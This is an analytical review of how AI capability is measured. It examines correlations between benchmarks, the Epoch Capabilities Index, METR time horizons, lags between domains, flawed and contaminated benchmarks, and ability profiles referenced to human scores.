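The fall from 92% to 64% is between a group of eight models and a group of four. Four models are too few for parallel analysis, as Krakauer acknowledges, and even with seven models, random data exceed 64% one time in twenty. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.43 measured on four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.98. The results for the last group therefore can't show whether the general factor is weaker, unchanged or absent.

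Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this group and interprets it as a hint of a second dimension. But the four eigenvalues must add up to 4, and the first accounts for 64% of that, or 2.56, so the second can be at most 1.44. The calculation appears to have divided by three instead of four, and the corrected value would be 1.41.

The first principal component would explain a smaller share of the variance in benchmark scores in a sample of similar models, even if the abilities were just as closely linked. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general ability and an independent deviation specific to the benchmark, and that the deviations have a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 20 points in a varied group of models, the correlation between any two benchmarks is 400/(400 + 25) = 0.94, and the first component's share for four benchmarks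 is 96%. In a group of close rivals whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation is 25/(25 + 25) = 0.5 and the share is 62.5%.

The range of ability differs between Krakauer's groups. On his 0-to-100 scale of overall ability, the second period includes Llama 2 70B Chat, at 0, and GPT-4, at 58. That period lasted 13 months, while the third lasted about six. By the fourth, leading models were close to the maximum score on several of the tests, which further reduced the differences between them. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own data, where models released years apart rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, but the order of recent models may change from one benchmark to the next.

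When Krakauer adds models one at a time and keeps the earlier ones, the first share on four benchmarks never falls below 90%. It peaks at 95.5% in early 2024 and ends at 93.3%. He argues that the many early models hide a recent decline. His best evidence for that decline comes from two groups of seven models on five benchmarks, where the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. Since each period is short, he argues, the passage of time can't explain the difference. That may be right, but models released within a short period can still differ greatly in ability. His significance tests also compare each group with random data rather than with the other group.

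He also reports that the general factor "rotated" by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample, meaning that the factor's weights on the five benchmarks changed. The old and new weights have a similarity of 0.994 (1 means identical), so the general factor changed very little.

We think the claim is unproven. Developers may well have started to specialise, but a convincing test would need equally sized groups of models from different years, with a similar range of overall ability, and benchmarks that are not close to saturation. The Artificial Analysis data from July 2026 show no sign of a collapse, since one component still accounted for 79.4% of the variance across a broader set of tests.

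Another of Krakauer's results appears to support a trade-off between abilities. After removing the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade one ability for another, for example knowledge for programming.

However, the method produces negative correlations. The first component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With K benchmarks of equal variance, the average correlation after this step is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks, so Krakauer's −0.24 is almost exactly what pure noise would give.

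The pattern of these correlations may still be informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science tended to go together (+0.59), as did school mathematics and programming (+0.53). But the correlations are between relative strengths, so a model whose score rises from 50 to 70 in knowledge and from 50 to 90 in programming counts as having become relatively weaker in knowledge.

### Models that solve different questions

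Two models with the same score may fail on different questions. If a single dimension determined every answer, a weaker model would never solve a question that a stronger one missed, and combining models would bring no benefit. The size of that benefit therefore measures how much a single ranking leaves out.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much accuracy would rise if each question went to the model with the best chance of answering it correctly. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, while choosing the best model for each question would average 88.8%. The gain was largest on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 70.5% to 86.4%.

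Fowler and colleagues describe the overall gain as a 54% reduction in errors. This figure is the average of 16 percentages, and benchmarks with few errors left strongly influence it. An increase from 97.4% to 99.5% on a Python programming test, for example, counts as an 80% reduction. The average error rate across the benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of 36%.

Measuring the oracle's advantage is difficult because the model that did best on a question may just have been lucky. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten attempts each, the luckiest would typically have a success rate of about 79%, so an oracle that picked that model would appear to gain 29 points when the true gain is zero. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what the oracle would score with unlimited attempts. In their data, luck had inflated the oracle's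 accuracy by only 1.2% on average, though on the programming test BigCodeBench the correction lowered it from 53.6% to 49.1%.

Their headline figure, an 82% reduction in errors, comes from a different calculation, in which the models answer first and a perfect judge that costs nothing then picks a correct answer if there is one. Accuracy averages 91.7% with one answer from each model and 95.2% with ten from each, or up to 210 answers per question. This method counts every lucky guess as a success. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options, the judge reaches 100% with one answer from each model, but 21 models guessing at random would include the right option 99.8% of the time.

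The 6.4-point gain from the first oracle is thus the more relevant measure of how much the models complement each other. It is an upper limit, since no real system can always pick the model that will succeed. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models, so they have a commercial interest in large gains.

Part of the gain may come from isolated facts that one model happens to have learned, and part from broader strengths. Fowler and colleagues cite a medical example of broader strengths, in which GPT-4's base version beat Med-PaLM 2 on genetics (97.0% to 92.0%) but trailed it on professional medicine (93.8% to 95.2%). In their simulations, the advantage of choosing between models grew as the questions covered a more even mixture of topics. Differences of this size are compatible with the high correlations between benchmarks, because a benchmark's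 total score averages over many questions and doesn't show which ones each model got right.

### Level and evenness

As with the invented models A, B and C, even a perfect correlation doesn't show how high the scores are, because rescaling removes each benchmark's average and spread before the analysis. If every model lost 40 points on a test of spatial reasoning, all the correlations and components would stay the same, although the models would be much more uneven. We therefore can't infer from a general factor whether models are broad but shallow or deep but narrow.

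The method is particularly bad at detecting weaknesses that all models share. If every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, its column has almost no variation except noise, so the benchmark will correlate weakly with the rest or drop out of the analysis. The same happens when all models score close to 100%. An ability that no benchmark tests doesn't appear in the table, and Mineault, Griffiths and Escola found that developers' launch documents rarely include tests of some kinds of thinking. To find shared weaknesses, researchers have to compare the scores themselves with a fixed standard, such as skilled people's scores on the same tasks.

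## How fast scores have risen, and in which domains

Raw benchmark scores show how much models have improved only until the benchmark saturates, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. A test that was hard for GPT-4 may therefore be useless for comparing the leading models of 2026. Tracking progress for longer requires a scale that still works after individual tests saturate.

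### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one of them can answer nearly all.

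On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (invented figures), a model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, one at 170 scores 88% and one at 180 scores 95%. Ten more points of capability therefore add 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but only 7 near the top.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone, by searching for the values that fit them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third. For example, an old model tested only on an easy benchmark can be compared with a new model tested only on a hard one if a middling model was tested on both. The calculation uses no release dates or computing budgets, so nothing in it forces newer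 models to score higher.

The current version of the index draws on 41 benchmarks and requires at least four results per model. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. However, a step from 100 to 110 is supposed to count for as much as one from 140 to 150.

GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with a score of 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own work tasks (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

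The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so its rank among its closest rivals is unclear, though it is clearly ahead of GPT-4.

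A narrow model can be excellent at its speciality and still get a low ECI. Suppose a model takes four benchmarks like the invented one above. It scores 88% on the programming benchmark, as a model at 170 would, and 27% on the other three, as a model at 140 would. The single capability value that best fits all four scores is about 147. A real example is DeepSeek Coder 33B, which was trained mostly on code and has an ECI of 96. Yi-34B, a general model of almost the same size released on the same day, has an ECI of 117.

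The same calculation shows that gains in a single domain can raise the index, which weakens it as evidence of growing breadth. If a model at 140 on all four benchmarks improved only in programming, from 27% to 88%, its ECI would rise to 147, equivalent to half a year of progress at the recent rate.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks a measure that is easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

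p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds on about 65% of tasks that take a person two and a half hours, and on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon, the same ratio that Mineault and colleagues reported. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of a minute and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

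A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability varies from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so they overstate how long the work would take someone who already knew it.

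The table below compares the two measures. It uses the horizons and confidence intervals that METR published in January 2026, before a March correction lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 (74–201) |
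| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 (170–729) |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points and the horizon grew 61-fold, or almost six doublings. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The slowest of these rates is about 3.6-fold growth per year, and the fastest is about 17-fold.

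The newest horizons are unreliable because METR has too few hard tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few more successes or failures can change the estimate substantially.

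The choice of tasks matters for older models as well. When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These changes alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### Whether the scales can show acceleration

ECI and time horizon agree closely. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of its time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A rise of 14 points a year therefore implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is nearly identical to METR's estimate for models since 2023. This match is limited evidence of agreement because the conversion from points to doublings comes from METR's own data.

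*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither the ECI nor the time horizon can show how quickly capability is growing. Plotted against time, the ECI seems to rise steadily and the horizon seems to rise explosively, but the two graphs are essentially the same except for their vertical axes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

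For the ECI, the problem is the S-shaped curve, which determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. According to the essay, this is a minor problem on its own, and a greater concern is that people design and choose benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Capability could be growing more slowly while new benchmarks separate models over narrower and narrower ranges of ability. Distinguishing this from steady growth with the index requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once shifted and stretched. If that assumption fails, the index still ranks models correctly, but the distances between them mean little. A change in how people made benchmarks around 2024 could then have produced the acceleration in both measures.

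This is a good reason to distrust precise claims about acceleration, such as the claim that the pace doubled in April 2024. It doesn't cast doubt on whether models improved, because their ranking doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. It also matters less for comparisons between domains, provided they are made in years.

### How far apart the domains are

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time horizon to other kinds of tasks. METR estimated how long people take to complete the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, then found the time horizons that best fit the models' published scores. METR assumed a β of 0.6 where only a benchmark's overall score was available.

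In science questions, competition mathematics and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, but they were growing at similar rates. METR used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software, based on how long it drives between failures, and found only about 0.6 doublings a year. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

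The time-horizon method did not work for videos because length had little to do with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which has no practical meaning.

These are rough estimates. For competition mathematics, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how students should divide their time in a three-hour exam, and he timed himself on an easier set of problems. The low figure for computer use may also reflect one specific weakness. The paper on OSWorld, the main computer-use benchmark, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But models were about as weak on WebArena, where they can read a web page's text instead of looking at an image, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

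Computer use trails the stronger domains by a factor of about 50 in time horizon, or about 5.6 doublings (2^5.6 ≈ 50). If horizons double every four months, that is a lag of about 23 months, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. The range of 40 to 100 for the gap gives 21 to 27 months. The lag is more sensitive to the doubling time, since a factor of 50 corresponds to 11 months if horizons double every two months and to almost three years if they double every six.

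Measuring the gap as a lag in years also avoids most of the problem with vertical axes. The lag depends only on when software tasks reached the level computer use has reached now, and that date is the same whether the chart shows minutes, logarithms or ranks.

If the horizons in both domains double every four months, the weaker domain never catches up. Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use. A year later, they are 800 and 16 minutes. Both have grown eightfold, so the software horizon is still 50 times as long and computer use is still 23 months behind, while the difference in minutes has grown from 98 to 784. Models have gained depth in both domains, but their profile is just as uneven when measured by the ratio or the lag.

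To catch up, the weaker domain's time horizon would have to double faster for a long time. If the horizon for computer use doubled every three months and the one for software every four, the gap would shrink by a twelfth of a doubling each month and take more than five and a half years to close. If computer use doubled every two months instead, the gap would close in just under two years. As it closed, the ratio between the horizons would fall and the lag in years would shrink. But self-driving doubled only 0.6 times a year, compared with three times for software, so its lag grew by almost ten months every year.

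A shrinking gap in percentage scores does not prove that a domain is catching up. Suppose software scores rise from 95% to 99% while computer-use scores rise from 50% to 80%. The gap falls from 45 percentage points to 19, but the odds of success grow more than fivefold in software (from 19:1 to 99:1) and only fourfold in computer use (from 1:1 to 4:1). Under the ECI's formula, software's lead has grown if the slopes are equal.

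### Newer evidence on domains

METR's comparison is now more than a year old, and nothing as broad has replaced it. If the lag had stayed constant, a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes in March 2025 would have doubled five times by November 2026, to about an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use benchmark, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. These are the models' own times, so they can't be converted into horizons without knowing how long people take.

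Epoch AI now also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the first two keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. GPT-6 Astra has a general ECI of 166, a mathematics ECI of 170 and a software ECI of 164. Its mathematics scores are therefore what we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general ECI than GPT-6 Astra, at 164, but a higher software ECI, at 167.

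These indexes can't show which domain has improved faster. Each is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Even if models had improved twice as much in mathematics as in software between those two releases, the mathematics and software indexes would both rise 20 points. Like the correlations between benchmarks, the indexes don't reveal weaknesses that all models share.

Models from different developers have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software than their general ECI implied and worse in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress at the general rate. This is much shorter than the two-year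 lag in computer use, but developers train heavily in both mathematics and software, and answers in both are easy to check.

### Three benchmarks that rose quickly

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the set in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, according to a table that Vellum, which sells software for building AI applications, took from OpenAI's announcement.

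The best ECI rose by only about 18 points in those 14 months. On a benchmark with the hypothetical slope of 0.1, the same gain would have raised a score of 5% to about 25%. How quickly a benchmark saturates therefore depends on how similar its questions are in difficulty as well as on how quickly models improve, so a jump from 5% to 98% doesn't mean that models became 20 times better at mathematics.

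Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from experts in about a hundred subjects. The leading models scored below 10% when it came out in January 2025. That November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Developers now often report scores that models achieved with web search or other tools, and those scores are hard to compare with the early results.

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real problems in open-source Python software a model can fix. GPT-4o solved 33% with the best available harness when OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9% in November 2025. Scores thus rose 48 percentage points in 15 months, on tasks that look more like ordinary work than those in the other two benchmarks.

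### Errors and leaked answers

All three benchmarks contained many flawed items. Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, so the 5% score from 2025 and the 97.6% score from 2026 are based on different sets of problems. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers.

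In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of these but solved every other problem would score 84%, only slightly above Claude Opus 4.5's score.

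Such flaws hide progress near the top of the scale, because better models can't gain the missing points through skill. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so a score well above 84% could reflect memory rather than skill. Contamination raises scores, while flawed items lower them, and a single percentage doesn't show how large either effect is.

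Developers can also train towards a benchmark without having its answers. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading closed ones than they are. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. This reduces the effect of developers choosing which results to publish, but it can't remove the effect of training towards the benchmark.

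### Which tasks become benchmarks

Even a flawless benchmark may be easier than the work it is meant to represent. METR expects this of nearly all benchmarks because their tasks are easy to run and score. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with the same properties, since the model must attempt each one many times and have every attempt scored. The tasks on which performance is easiest to measure are therefore also among the easiest for models to improve on.

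How much this distorts the trend depends on whether horizons on real tasks are shorter by a constant factor or grow more slowly, and METR doesn't know which. For example, if horizons are ten times shorter on real software tasks than on benchmark tasks and both double every four months, performance on real tasks trails by about 13 months and the measured growth rate is correct. If horizons on real tasks double only every eight months, the lag grows by another six months each year, and the benchmark trend becomes a worse guide the further it is extended.

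The choice of domains has a similar effect. Researchers tend to build tests for abilities that seem within reach, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero attracts little interest. METR considers it plausible that many benchmarks cover domains where progress was already likely in the months after publication. Another form of selection affected Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that the leading models of the time could answer. This pushed the first scores towards zero. Some of the later rise would have occurred even if newer models were no more capable, because different models fail on different questions.

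Selection bias seriously weakens the finding that domains improve at similar rates. Computer use was the only domain with short horizons in METR's comparison, and OSWorld was the only benchmark of its kind. The comparison omitted most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR identifies as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Several benchmarks together provide strong evidence of rapid gains in mathematics, science questions and software, but they can't show whether models are improving as quickly in work that is expensive to score.

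## Ability profiles compared with people

Correlations between benchmarks don't reveal weaknesses that all models share, so finding those weaknesses requires scores from people. In an invented example, three models score 30, 40 and 50 on a test of visual puzzles and 60, 70 and 80 on a science test, while the average person scores 90 on the puzzles and 40 on the science test. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but comparison with the human scores shows that all three are worse than the average person at the puzzles and better at science. Without the human scores, the puzzles would look like the harder test, although people find them much easier.

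Human scores also provide a common unit, since a researcher can convert a model's score on each test into the share of people the model outperforms. Doing this for a range of abilities gives an ability profile.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the theory to some extent.

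Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, weighted each at 10%, and described tasks for each that a well-educated adult should be able to do. The table shows the score for each ability as a percentage of full marks.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | describing the end of the Cold War | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | finding the typos in a text | 60 | 100 |
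| Mathematics | solving a calculus problem | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | putting a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 40 | 40 |
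| Visual processing | finding the path through a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | judging whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | reacting to a simple signal | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 was strongest in mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, all of which benefit from large amounts of training text. It was weakest at storing new long-term memories, for which both models scored zero. Retrieval did not improve between the two models, because both recalled facts fluently but often made things up.

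On the rough evidence of the table, GPT-5 was both broader and deeper than GPT-4. It scored at least 50 on five abilities, compared with two for GPT-4, and at least 90 on three, compared with none. Its scores were more uneven in absolute terms but less uneven relative to their average. The standard deviation across the ten abilities rose from 27 points to 31, but fell from 100% of the average score to 55%.

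On this scale, 100% represents a "highly proficient" adult who has mastered every tested ability. It is not a percentile, and many educated people would presumably score lower. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. The scale stops at 100%, so a model that can do research mathematics gets no more credit than one that can do school calculus. Anyone can grade a model by hand against the task descriptions, rather than using a fixed test with an automatic score. This makes the framework harder to train towards, but graders may disagree.

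In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is therefore the score of a model from August 2025, GPT-5, and newer models may have improved on several of its weaknesses, especially those in vision and sound.

### How the total treats a weak ability

The total depends on how the list divides up human ability. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one category instead of three of the ten, GPT-5's average would fall from 57% to 47% and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so would be seriously impaired by a form of amnesia.

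The overall score also depends on how the ability scores are combined. An arithmetic mean lets a strong ability make up for a weak one point for point. A geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so a very low score pulls the overall score down sharply. A minimum counts only the weakest ability.

*RAIL* (2026) tests audio models on five abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and compares them with people on a subset of the questions. A language model grades the answers. Kimi-Audio, an open model, scored higher than people in reasoning (70.0 to 55.7) and memory (69.8 to 61.5). It trailed them slightly in acquired knowledge, more in processing efficiency, and most in auditory processing (51.9 to 64.0).

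| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, uneven: 95, 95, 95, 95, 10 | 78.0 | 60.6 | 10.0 |
| Invented, even: 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi-Audio in *RAIL* | 64.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 |
| People in *RAIL* | 63.3 | 63.2 | 55.7 |

The uneven invented profile scores higher on the arithmetic mean but lower on the other two measures. Kimi-Audio is slightly ahead of people on either mean but behind them on the minimum. Someone who saw only its overall score might conclude that it understands sound as well as people do, even though its largest deficit is in hearing.

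Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58% by the arithmetic mean (he used a figure one point above the current one), 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. On Fourati's average, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

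The 16% is less informative than it looks because it depends heavily on how Fourati handles a zero score. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. With the current scores, that floor gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 15%, while a floor of 1% would give 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between the two floors.

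The same problem affects measurements of progress. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30%, and concludes that a modest improvement in the weakest ability can bring disproportionate gains. On the current scores, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%. But well over half of the rise in the geometric mean comes from the first percentage point added to the memory score.

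Fourati also argues that his measure agrees better with difficult reasoning benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's combined score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human abilities aren't on the same scale. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have matched a different average.

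The best rule for combining scores depends on how abilities combine in practice. If a job needs every ability, the weakest one limits the result and the minimum score is the best guide. If people can choose to give a model only the tasks that suit it, its other weaknesses matter little. Many cases fall in between because one ability can partly replace another. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions". Developers compensate for missing long-term memory by putting whole codebases into the model's working memory, and for unreliable recall by adding a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these workarounds as brittle and expect the use of working memory to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Still, a model that can work around a missing ability for a few hours is more useful than its near-zero score would lead one to expect.

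### Measuring unevenness in human units

Google DeepMind published two papers in early 2026 on how to build such profiles. The first, by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, defines unevenness as a departure from the human pattern. Each score x becomes a distance from the human average μ, in units of the human standard deviation σ:

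z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks, with each z-score capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The index is illustrated with two benchmarks, the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| Model | AIME score out of 15 | z | ARC-AGI-1 score | z | Average z | J |
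|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at about the 97th percentile of people in mathematics and the 16th on visual reasoning puzzles, assuming that human scores follow a normal distribution. Its successor improved at both, but much more on the puzzles, so it had a more even profile.

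With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores, and Morris and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of the method. It has two problems that a larger profile would share. The first is saturation. Gemini 3 Pro was already within a point of the maximum on AIME, so its measured lead in mathematics could hardly grow, even if its ability improved greatly. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47 and so look even smoother.

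The second is the choice of people. The human baseline for mathematics is a group of experts, while the baseline for the puzzles is closer to the general population. Ordinary adults would score far lower on AIME, so using them as the baseline would raise the models' z-scores in mathematics. If both models reached the cap of 3, the index would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

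J measures only evenness, so a system that was equally bad at everything would have a J of zero. Morris and colleagues therefore also track the "floor" of a model's abilities. They hypothesise that very jagged systems will tend to complement human workers, whereas smoother ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheap enough to replace people quickly. They do not settle which tasks should make up the profile. A list of cognitive abilities would be short but might not predict practical usefulness. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but there are thousands of them. The tasks people give to models matter most to policymakers, but they change with the technology.

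### Ten faculties and the search for measured profiles

The second paper, by Burnell and colleagues, lists eight basic cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, inhibition and flexibility). It also lists problem solving and social cognition, which combine the basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to report it.

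Their procedure is to test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The results should include a margin of uncertainty, since a badly designed task may measure the wrong faculty and a model may answer the same question differently each time.

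Burnell and colleagues interpret a profile mainly by its weakest faculty. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real work, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. Few people meet this second standard. If the faculties were uncorrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate positively, so the true share must be larger, but it would still be well under half.

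The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical because Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient to produce real ones. In March 2026, Google announced a $200,000 contest for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on June 1. Nobody appears to have published a measured profile covering all ten faculties since then.

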